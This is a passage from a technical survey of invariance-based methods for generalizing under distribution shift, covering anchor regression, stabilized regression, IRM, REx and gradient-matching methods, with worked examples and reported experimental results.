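where the weights $\omega^e$ add up to 1. It assumes a reference environment whose noise terms have the smallest second moments, though Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition. At $\gamma = 0$ the method fits the reference environment alone, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. If the environments differ only in their averages, it gives the same solutions as anchor regression. If the variances differ too, it protects against shifts in strictly more directions.

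For example, suppose the two hospitals differ only in their test devices, whose noise has variance 1 in one and 3 in the other. The noise in the disease has variance 1 in both. Anchor regression puts a weight of 1/3 on the test reading for every $\gamma$, whereas DRIG puts a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$ on it, which is the best weight for a hospital whose device has noise variance $1+\gamma$. DRIG's weight falls to 0.1 at $\gamma = 8$ and approaches zero as $\gamma$ grows, which leaves the causal rule.

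A larger $\gamma$ does not always bring DRIG closer to the causal rule. In the original example, where the variances of the exposure and of the noise in the disease both rise from 10 to 20, DRIG gives the best fit for a hospital where both variances equal $10 + 5\gamma$, so its weight on the test reading approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. That weight is right if future hospitals differ in the same way, but it predicts badly if the test breaks.

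### Stabilized regression and the stable blanket

Stabilized regression looks for the most accurate predictor among those whose relation to the target is stable. Suppose a disease depends on exposure $X_1$, and there are two tests for the disease. The first test, $X_2$, reads too high by 1 in one training hospital and too low by 1 in the other, while the second, $X_3$, works the same way in every hospital. All noise terms have variance 1. Predicting the disease from $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1, and adding $X_3$ lowers it to 0.5 in every hospital. Least squares on all three variables has an error of 0.4 in the two training hospitals, but 4.36 in a hospital where $X_2$ is off by 10.

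Pfister and colleagues call the set $\{X_1, X_3\}$ the stable blanket of $Y$. Its definition starts from the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all others useless for predicting $Y$. In a causal graph without cycles or hidden common causes, the Markov blanket consists of the direct causes of $Y$, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The stable blanket leaves out any direct effect that an environment acts on and everything downstream of it. It keeps the direct causes of $Y$, the remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those remaining effects.

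If no environment changes anything, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket, and if environments act on every variable except $Y$, it shrinks to the direct causes of $Y$. Pfister and colleagues prove that, if no environment acts on $Y$ directly, the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error of any set of inputs whose relation to $Y$ is the same in all environments. In the example, anchor regression's weight on the faulty test is $1/(3+2\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\gamma \to \infty$, so anchor regression approaches the same predictor.

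Because the graph is unknown in practice, the method estimates the predictor by averaging regressions. Like ICP, it fits a regression to each subset of the inputs and tests it for stability, for instance with a Chow test, which compares regression coefficients between two groups. Of the subsets that pass, it keeps those that predict about as well as the best one and gives their regressions equal weight. With more than about 15 inputs, it first screens out weakly predictive inputs and may then sample subsets at random.

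Wrongly keeping an unstable subset does more harm here than in ICP. The subset is used in the prediction, and if it predicts very well in training, it also raises the accuracy cutoff that the truly stable subsets have to meet. The method therefore depends on having enough data to detect instability.

Pfister and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets with ten inputs each, making the test shifts up to ten times as large as the training shifts. The stable blanket differed from the Markov blanket in 458 of the data sets. In those, only stabilized regression and the instrumental variables limit stayed accurate in the new environments, and stabilized regression had the lower error. In the other 542, all methods did about equally well, except that instrumental variables did slightly worse.

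Pfister and colleagues applied their method to liver samples from 57 inbred strains of mice on a low-fat or high-fat diet, with diet as the environment. The data contained the protein levels of 3,939 genes in 315 samples. The target was *Hmgcs1*, a gene involved in making cholesterol, and the data included 16 of the 25 genes known to belong to the same pathway. Of the 19 genes they annotated in the results, ten belong to that pathway, three belong to adjacent ones, three have a plausible link to it, and three have no clear connection.

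Across seven pathways, stabilized regression usually recovered known members at least as well as its competitors, though on protein data a simple ranking by correlation also often did very well. The method also sorts genes by whether their relation to the target changes with diet. This would be its main advantage for a biologist, but pathway membership can't confirm the sorting because it shows only that two genes are related.

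### A test on intensive-care records

The largest test of anchor regression so far uses records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used the database as the anchor and predicted kidney and circulatory problems hours ahead. They tested models on each of six similar databases after training on the other five, and used three less similar databases, including one from a Chinese children's hospital, only for testing. In addition to testing the linear method, they introduced anchor boosting, which adds the anchor penalty to a predictor built from many small decision trees, although the robustness theorem does not cover this version.

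Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the penalty from the same model, which allows a direct comparison with ERM. For creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, a larger $\gamma$ cut the squared error of the boosted model by about 1% in four databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear model improved by 1% to 3% in three databases. Results for the other outcomes were similar but uneven, and some databases did not benefit.

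Londschien and colleagues argue that these gains are larger than they look. They counted how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match each imported model. In several databases, the penalty roughly doubled that number. At this scale, adding patients reduces error slowly, so matching even a small drop in error can take many more patients. But in the children's hospital, where the error fell most, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the imported model, with or without the penalty.

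The penalty also helped when the anchor was a set of diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. These codes depend on the patient's condition, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also assumes equal noise, but the databases differed widely in how hard their patients were to predict. The gains are therefore evidence that the penalty can help even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, but the theory doesn't explain their size.

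### Choosing γ

In the theorem, $\gamma$ bounds the squared size of future shifts relative to those in training, so someone who expects shifts at most twice as large would set $\gamma$ to 4. If the inputs, target and anchor are jointly Gaussian, $\gamma$ also corresponds to a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. For example, minimizing the 95% quantile requires $\gamma = 3.84$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on that formula when the data aren't Gaussian, and recommend cross-validation instead. This means leaving out whole environments, fitting the model to the rest for several values of $\gamma$, and picking the value with the lowest error at a chosen quantile. They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting demand from the weather with the date as the anchor. For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best $\gamma$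 was about 2, which gave an error 10% lower than least squares. They picked this value using the same held-out days they scored it on, so the improvement is somewhat overstated.

Cross-validation can't reveal a shift larger than any in the data. In the simulations by Pfister and colleagues, anchor regression with a cross-validated $\gamma$ failed once the test shifts were larger than the training shifts. In the intensive-care study, cross-validation that left out one database at a time usually selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the other three. Choosing $\gamma$ by the worst database instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, because the worst database may be the one whose patients are hardest to predict.

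Prior knowledge about the size of shifts is also hard to use when choosing $\gamma$. In the linear intensive-care models, making the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger lowered the best $\gamma$ by about a factor of ten, which no existing theory explains.

The choice of $\gamma$ doesn't matter when the fits at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \to \infty$ agree, because every value in between then gives the same coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in that case, under their linear model and a condition that can be tested on the data, the error stays constant under shifts of any size in the anchor's directions. With further assumptions, the coefficients are also causal effects.

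When the fits differ, a small sample from the new setting is the best guide, since it can be used to select $\gamma$ and refit the model. For five of the six similar databases, Londschien and colleagues estimate that the outside data were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, but added nothing once a hospital had data from 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients.

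## Learning an invariant representation: invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction, anchor regression and stabilized regression all start from a list of measured variables, such as an exposure or a test reading. An image has no such list, because the causes are in the scene the camera recorded, not in single pixels. A program that receives only pixels must construct features, such as an animal's shape, before anyone can check whether their relation to the label is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed learning the features and enforcing the stability of that relation in a single optimization.

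Designers of neural networks already build in the invariances they know about. Convolutions, for example, help a network recognize a cow wherever it stands in the frame. IRM is meant to find invariances that nobody has specified, using the differences between environments that shuffling the data would erase. It doesn't require a causal graph. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, doesn't specify which quantity causes which, but it holds in every laboratory, and Arjovsky and colleagues treat that constancy as the main feature of causation. They also expect IRM to produce a roughly correct predictor from a relation that is only roughly stable, whereas a statistical test either keeps a set of variables or rejects it.

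"Invariant Risk Minimization" suggests that the method may not help everywhere. People label photographs by looking at them, and they do so in much the same way in every environment, so ERM should work well given enough varied data. But when an X-ray is paired with a biopsy result, the tumor affects both, and the relation between the two can change from one hospital to the next.

### Why training for the worst environment isn't enough

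A simpler idea is to train for the worst of the training environments. Robust optimization minimizes

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments and the baseline $r_e$ makes allowance for environments that are harder to predict. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. Minimizing the maximum is the same as minimizing a number $M$ subject to $R^e(f) - r_e \leq M$ for every $e$. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution comes with weights $\alpha_e \geq 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

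$$\sum_e \alpha_e \nabla R^e(f) = 0.$$

This is also the condition for a stationary point of the weighted average risk $\sum_e \alpha_e R^e(f)$. The baselines only affect which weights apply.

In the original two-hospital example, the variance $s$ is 10 in the first hospital and 20 in the second. Baselines of zero put all the weight on the second hospital, while using the variance of $Y$ as the baseline puts it all on the first. The rule relies mostly on the test reading under any weighting of the two hospitals.

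### The objective

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a predictor $w$ on top of it, and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The constraint is a second optimization inside the first. It requires that, with $\Phi$ fixed, retraining $w$ on data from any single environment would not improve on the shared $w$ in that environment.

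A representation that keeps both the exposure $X_1$ and the test reading $X_2$ violates the constraint, because retraining gives different weights in the two hospitals. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint with $w = 1$, which gives the causal rule. A representation that outputs zero for every patient also satisfies it, but its total risk over the two hospitals is 60, compared with 30 for the causal rule, so minimizing the objective selects the causal rule.

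For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best unrestricted predictor is the conditional expectation of the target given the features. The constraint then holds if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. With cross-entropy, as Lopez-Paz notes, this becomes $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, which is the hypothesis of nonlinear ICP with learned features in place of a subset of the inputs.

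The condition applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. If every photograph reveals the country where it was taken, a representation that keeps this information shares no values between countries, and an unrestricted $w$ could use a separate rule for each country. Arjovsky and colleagues restrict $w$ to linear functions so that a relation learned from one range of feature values also applies to others.

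### From the constraint to a penalty

Solving the inner problem at every step of training would be very slow for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version, IRMv1. They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty,

$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \Big),$$

where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$.

For squared error and a linear $w$, the optimal predictor in an environment is $w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, with both expectations taken in that environment. The squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$ is a poor choice for $D$ because it can grow as $\Phi$ approaches an invariant representation. Suppose $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, where $c$ scales the test reading. In the first hospital the optimal weights are $1/11$ and $10/(11c)$. The second weight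 grows as $c$ shrinks, so the squared distance is 1.65 at $c = 1$, 83 at $c = 0.1$ and 8,265 at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$ the second feature vanishes and the distance drops to zero. Gradient descent from any other value of $c$ would therefore move away from the correct answer, $c = 0$.

The matrix inverse causes this problem. Multiplying it out gives a penalty based on the normal equations, the linear equations that a least-squares fit must satisfy:

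$$D_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] \big\|^2.$$

It is also zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, but in the example it equals $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to its minimum at $c = 0$.

Training can still shrink this penalty without making the predictor more stable. Halving every feature and doubling $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but divides $D_{lin}$ by four, and repeating this shrinks the penalty indefinitely. Fixing $w$ and optimizing only $\Phi$ prevents this. It excludes no predictors, because $\Phi$ can compensate for any invertible change to $w$. One valid choice is $w = (1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. Only the first feature then affects the prediction, so $\Phi$ needs to output only a single number, with $w$ fixed at 1.0.

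A fixed multiplier looks too crude to detect instability, but for linear predictors and convex losses Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it loses nothing. A linear rule with weights $v$ is an invariant predictor for some linear representation if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e,$$

which means that multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the risk in any environment. If $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$, rescaling it can't help, so the condition holds. Conversely, if the condition holds, one can take the prediction $v^\top x$ itself as the only feature, and convexity makes $w = 1$ optimal in every environment.

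With a single feature, $D_{lin}$ is one quarter of the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. That derivative also exists for other differentiable losses, which leads to the final form:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, and $w$ is used only to compute the gradient. In a classifier, multiplying the output by $w$ makes the predictions more or less confident. The penalty therefore measures whether changing the overall confidence would improve the fit in each environment. It can miss changes in the relation that rescaling would not correct.

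Networks train on small random batches, and squaring the gradient from one batch overestimates the penalty because it adds the variance of the sampling noise. This bias can reverse the ranking of two rules. With batches of 100 patients from the first hospital, the squared gradient averages 4.0 for the causal rule and 1.1 for the pooled rule, although the true penalties are 0 and 0.34. Multiplying the gradients from two independent batches removes the bias, because the expected product is the square of the true gradient. The original code does this by splitting each batch in half.

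### The penalty in the two hospitals

For squared error, the derivative in the penalty is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(Y - f)]$, where $f$ is the prediction. Under the causal rule $f = X_1$, the error $Y - X_1$ is noise independent of $X_1$, so the derivative is zero in both hospitals.

The pooled fit has weights 1/16 and 15/16, and for this rule $\mathbb{E}[f\,(Y - f)] = 15(s - 15)/256$. The derivative is 0.59 in the first hospital and −0.59 in the second. Multiplying the predictions by 0.985 in the first hospital and by 1.008 in the second would improve the fit in each. The two effects cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM selects this rule. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so the penalty is 0.34 per hospital.

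These penalties are small compared with the difference in risk. The risks add up to 1.9 for the pooled fit and 30 for the causal rule, so the causal rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than the pooled fit only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. At moderate values of $\lambda$, rules between the two have a lower objective than either. The best linear rule has a weight of 0.23 on the test reading at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, and the weight is still 0.03 at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$.

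As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the weight on the test reading goes to zero. The only linear rules with zero penalty in both hospitals are the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero. Each environment contributes one equation, so problems with more inputs generally need more environments. With squared error, the solutions of each equation form an ellipsoid, and the invariant rules lie where the ellipsoids intersect. This intersection can consist of separate pieces, one of which contains the zero rule, so the result of training may depend on its starting point.

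### Simulated regressions

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the same problem, with ten causes of the target and ten effects. They created eight variants by switching three complications on or off. A hidden variable could influence causes, target and effects. The noise that differed between environments could be in the target or in its effects. In half the variants, the method received only mixtures of the twenty inputs, so no single input was a cause and selecting variables could not succeed. They trained on three environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5, and also used the last one to choose $\lambda$.

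IRMv1 gave the most accurate weights in all eight variants, for both the causes and the effects, whose correct weight is zero. In most variants, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP correctly gave little weight to the effects but also rejected most of the causes.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They first give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip it with probability 25% to get the final label. Even a model that recognizes every digit can therefore predict the final label from the digit only 75% of the time. They then color the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but reverse the color with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

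Color is therefore the better predictor in training, with an average accuracy of 85%, but its accuracy falls to 10% at test time. The only clue that color is spurious is that its error rate differs between the two training environments, at 20% in one and 10% in the other. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
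| ERM on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than color and digit together can explain, so the network must also have memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy is 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher at test, where it is 6 points below the model trained without color. IRM's predictions were not perfectly invariant, since the relation between the network's output and the label still differed between environments, mostly at extreme outputs, where there were few images to estimate it from.

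IRM's success here is evidence that the penalty can remove a spurious feature from a neural network using only two environments. It is weaker evidence that IRM is better than other methods. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching the distribution of features given the label could in principle work equally well on this task, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every environment.

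Training also requires care in choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ and when to apply it. A classifier that uses only color and is always 85% confident has a penalty of 0.0075 in each training environment. Switching to the digit raises the loss by 0.14, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 19 for the switch to lower the total objective. According to the notes for an independent version of the code, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the original program starts with no penalty and then jumps to a high one. The programmer, who had struggled to make training stable, thought the key was to start with what is effectively ERM. A likely reason is that a network with zero output also has zero penalty, so a heavy penalty from the start can keep the network from learning anything.

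### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the constraint with a game in which the environments are the players. Each environment $e$ has its own predictor $w^e$, but all environments must use the average of these predictors, $w^{av}$. The environments take turns, each adjusting its $w^e$ to minimize $R^e(w^{av} \circ \Phi)$ while the others stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no environment can lower its risk by changing only its own predictor.

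A predictor is invariant if and only if it comes from an equilibrium. To see why every equilibrium yields an invariant predictor, suppose that some other predictor $w'$ had lower risk in environment $e$ than the average predictor does. With $n$ environments, environment $e$ could lower its risk by switching to $n w'$ minus the sum of the other environments' predictors, which would make the average $w'$, so the original state was not an equilibrium. The proof requires only that sums and multiples of allowed predictors are also allowed, so $w$ need not be linear.

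Ahuja and colleagues tested one version that learns $\Phi$ and another that gives the players the raw input. They used Colored MNIST and three similar data sets, including one in which patches of noise replaced color. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs for the invariance methods.

| Data set | ERM | Worst-case training | Game, raw input | Game, learned $\Phi$ | IRMv1 |
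|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 | 15.2 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 | 29.2 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 |
| Colored Desprites | 10.0 | 10.3 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 |
| Noise patches | 20.1 | 25.6 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 |

Training for the worst environment did little better than ERM, as the reweighting result suggests it would. The games were about as accurate as IRMv1 overall, and their accuracy varied much less between runs. On Colored Desprites, though, all three invariance methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

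The games did not converge in these experiments. On Colored Fashion MNIST, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the average predictor relied on color, and about 75%, when it mostly didn't. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy dipped below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The test results therefore depend on stopping when training accuracy is low, which is the right choice only if one already knows that the most predictive feature is spurious.

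A follow-up paper, *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020), explains the swings in the linear case. It proves that when two environments play on the raw inputs, an equilibrium exists only if their separate least-squares fits agree. The best weight on the test reading is 0.909 in one hospital and 0.952 in the other, so no equilibrium exists. Each hospital, on its turn, resets the combined weight to its own best value, so the second hospital's contribution keeps rising by 0.043 per round while the first's keeps falling by the same amount.

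Limiting the size of each player's weights guarantees that the game has an equilibrium. Suppose the inputs whose least-squares weights differ between the two environments are uncorrelated with all the other inputs. The combined weight on each of these inputs is then whichever of its two least-squares weights is closer to zero, or zero if they have opposite signs. For some linear models in which the spurious correlation comes only from a hidden common cause, Ahuja and colleagues prove that this brings the game's solution closer to the causal rule than ERM's solution, with only two environments.

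They also tried the limited game on a problem like that of the two hospitals, but with noise variances of 0.04 and 4. It gave weights of 0.95 on the cause and 0.05 on the effect, while IRMv1 gave 0.63 and 0.44, and ERM gave 0.34 and 0.67. The game succeeded here largely because of the low-noise environment, where the least-squares fit alone gives 0.96 and 0.04. With the original variances of 10 and 20, the same game would settle on the first hospital's fit, with a weight of 0.909 on the test reading.

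## Penalizing differences in risk or gradient between environments

IRM checks whether retraining the final predictor in each environment would lower its risk there. Comparing the risks themselves is simpler. On Colored MNIST, a network that relies on color has a lower risk where 10% of the colors are reversed than where 20% are, while a network that recognizes the digit has the same risk in both. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, therefore train for risks that are low and equal. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), needs only the risk in each environment and works with any model. They also expect it to protect against covariate shift, which IRM isn't designed to handle.

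### From the worst environment to extrapolated ones

REx starts from robust optimization, which minimizes the largest training risk. That is the same as minimizing the worst weighted average of the risks, with weights that add up to 1 and can't be negative. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so each such average is the risk on some mixture of the training environments. The minimax form of REx lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit $\alpha_{min}$ that the user sets:

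$$\max_{\sum_e \alpha_e = 1,\ \alpha_e \geq \alpha_{min}} \sum_e \alpha_e R^e = (1 - m\,\alpha_{min}) \max_e R^e + \alpha_{min} \sum_e R^e,$$

where $m$ is the number of environments. Setting $\alpha_{min} = 0$ gives robust optimization again.

Negative weights describe environments that lie beyond the training ones. With weights of 8 and −7 on the two Colored MNIST training environments, the share of reversed colors is $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$, the same as in the test environment. Swapping the weights gives −60%, which is impossible in a real data set. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the method may guard against such impossible distributions, and leave open how this affects training.

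Their second form, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_e R^e + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(\{R^e\}).$$

For two environments, the variance of the risks is a quarter of the squared difference between them. Suppose predictor A has risks of 1 and 3, and predictor B has a risk of 3.2 in both environments.

| Objective | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of risks (ERM) | 4 | 6.4 |
| Largest risk (robust optimization) | 3 | 3.2 |
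| Minimax REx, $\alpha_{min} = -1$ | 5 | 3.2 |
| V-REx, $\lambda = 10$ | 14 | 6.4 |

Although A has the lower risk in each environment, V-REx selects B when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.4, and the minimax form of REx selects B when $\alpha_{min}$ is below −0.1. The rationale is that if the shift between the training environments continued in the same direction, A's risk would keep rising while B's would not.

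Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable to train. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues objected that the V-REx penalty had little theoretical support. They proposed a slightly different penalty and a theory-based way to set its weight.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx and IRMv1 are closely related. A classifier that uses only color and is always 85% confident has risks of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two training environments. The variance of these risks is 0.0075, which is exactly the IRMv1 penalty for this classifier in each environment. It therefore makes sense that the two methods perform about equally well on this task.

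### When equal risks identify the causes

For linear models, Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks are enough to recover the causal coefficients if the environments include three different fixed settings of each input. If some coefficients are wrong, fixing the furthest downstream input with a wrong coefficient at a value $x$ makes the expected squared error a quadratic function of $x$. A quadratic takes the same value at most twice, so the three settings can't all have equal risk.

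A second theorem covers nonlinear models, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. Both results assume that the inputs include all direct causes of the target, that no environment acts on the target itself, and that the target is equally hard to predict from its causes in every environment (equal noise). IRM needs only the mean of the target given its causes to be stable. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) draws this contrast between methods based on invariant risks and methods based on invariant functions. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) likewise groups REx with methods that require more than a stable mean, and its theorems on IRM's failures extend to such penalties.

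To show what happens when the noise differs, Krueger and colleagues analyze a linear model built like the two-hospital example. With weights $a_1$ on the exposure and $a_2$ on the test reading, the risk is

$$R^e = (a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2 \sigma_1^2 + (1 - a_2)^2 \sigma_Y^2 + a_2^2 \sigma_2^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the exposure, the noise in the disease and the noise in the test device. If only one of these differs between hospitals, the risks are equal only when the factor in front of it is zero.

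| What differs between the hospitals | Condition for equal risks | Best rule that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the test device | $a_2 = 0$ | $\hat{Y} = X_1$ (causal) |
| Noise in the disease | $a_2 = 1$ | $\hat{Y} = X_2$ (test reading only) |
| Spread of exposure | $a_1 + a_2 = 1$ | $\hat{Y} = (X_1 + X_2)/2$, if the other two variances are equal |

When the noise in the disease differs between hospitals, REx discards the cause and keeps the effect. In the original hospitals, the causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, so its V-REx objective is $30 + 25\lambda$. The objective for the test reading alone is 2, so raising $\lambda$ only widens the gap between them.

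Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the variance of the target from each risk. That variance is 20 in one hospital and 40 in the other, so the causal rule's adjusted risks are −10 and −20, which are still unequal. The correct amount to subtract would be the variance of the noise, which the user doesn't know.

They saw the same failure in the simulated regressions that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to test IRMv1. When the noise in the effects differed between environments, the average squared error in REx's weights was at most 0.008. When the noise in the target differed, REx's error in the weights on the effects reached 19.2 in one variant, compared with 0.1 for IRMv1. Subtracting the variance of the target didn't solve the problem, and it spoiled the good results.

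### Colored MNIST with covariate shift

Equal risks can be useful even when there is no spurious feature to remove. Suppose some patients have an outcome of 2 and the rest an outcome of 0, and the model must predict the same number for everyone. If 80% of patients have the higher outcome in one training hospital and 90% in another, ERM predicts 1.7. In a hospital where only 10% have the higher outcome, the mean squared error of that prediction is 2.61. The only prediction with equal risk in both training hospitals is 1, which has an error of 1 in every hospital. A disadvantage of REx is that it penalizes a difference in risk the same way whether the model fits one environment poorly or that environment is just noisier.

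On the original Colored MNIST task, Krueger and colleagues kept the training settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM and changed only the penalty. Test accuracies for V-REx (68.7%), IRM (66.9%) and the minimax form (66.1%) were too close to rank, while robust optimization reached 22.3% and ERM 17.1%.

They then added covariate shift in three ways. The training environments differed in the share of low digits, in the share of particular digits within each class, or in which of two versions of each color appeared. A proportion $p$ controlled the shift, and at $p = 0$ the two environments had no inputs in common. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three variants.

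To check that poor settings weren't to blame, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each value of $p$. Under strong shift, IRM never did better than guessing. REx beat guessing in 4.4% of trials when the shift was in the share of low digits and 23.7% when it was in particular digits, both at $p = 0.1$, and in 2.0% when it was in color, at $p = 0.2$. This supports the claim that REx tolerates more covariate shift than IRM, but most settings failed for REx too. Under mild shift, IRM succeeded more often, because REx more often produced a network with higher accuracy in testing than in training. That usually means the network has learned a rule such as "the opposite of the color".

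### Agreement between gradients

Other researchers compare gradients, which describe how each weight in the network would have to change to reduce the risk. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has drawn arrows over the solutions in one and written out the answers in the other. A student can solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and the notes in the other, without learning chess. Averaging gradients across environments lets a network combine shortcuts in the same way, because a shortcut that works in only one environment still contributes to the average.

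The AND-mask updates a weight only if enough environments agree on the sign of its gradient. With ten environments and a threshold of 0.8, at least nine must agree. In one experiment, an intertwined pair of spirals separated the classes in every environment, but each environment also had its own simple shortcut. Of the methods compared, which included IRM, only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy.

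In another experiment, Parascandolo and colleagues treated every image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as its own environment. Even when the mask's threshold was low, it prevented the network from memorizing randomly assigned labels, while the network still learned normally from the correct ones. But they doubt that the mask is practical for every application.

A weight can stop changing when its gradients have different signs in different environments. *SAND-mask* (2021) addresses this problem by scaling each update according to how closely the gradients also agree in size.

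Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, compare whole gradients through their inner product. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients in two environments, a small gradient step that reduces the risk in A changes the risk in B in proportion to $-g_A \cdot g_B$. When the inner product is positive, learning from one environment also helps in the other. They therefore subtract $\lambda$ times the average inner product over pairs of environments from the usual loss.

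Directly training a model so that its gradients in different environments have a large dot product requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute. Fish, a faster algorithm, copies the model, trains the copy for one step on each environment in random order, and then moves the original part of the way toward the copy. Suppose there are two environments, A and B, whose risks have gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the original parameters. If the step on A comes first, the step on B uses a gradient of approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the risk in B. Averaged over both orders, the extra terms move the parameters in a direction that increases $g_A \cdot g_B$.

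Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task where one feature is 93% accurate everywhere, while each environment has another feature that is 97% accurate only there. ERM reaches 97% accuracy in training but 57% at test, and Fish reaches 93% in both. In a larger task, a network had to distinguish squares from ovals, and each training environment used a different pair of colors to mark the shapes. Fish exceeded 90% test accuracy with ten environments. ERM stayed near 50% until there were 20 environments and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish also fell to 50% when the researchers grouped the ten-environment data at random, so it depends on the environment labels.

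Evidence conflicts on whether Fish aligns gradients. Shi and colleagues found that the inner product between gradients rose during training on the shapes task. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found that on Colored MNIST and on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the angles between gradients fluctuated considerably and the gradients were less correlated than under ERM.

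Neither the AND-mask nor Fish directly enforces any of the four kinds of invariance. Their goal is closest to IRM's stable relation of target to features, but they act on how the network learns, and they can miss a shortcut that works in every training environment but better in some than in others. At the causal rule in the original hospitals, for example, the gradients for the weight on the test reading are −20 and −40, so increasing the weight lowers the risk in both hospitals. Starting from zero weights, the weight on the test reading rises to about 0.91 under the AND-mask, which is the best value for the first hospital.

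Fishr, by Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compares how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each environment. If $v^e$ lists these variances, one for each weight, and $\bar{v}$ is their average over the $m$ environments, the penalty is

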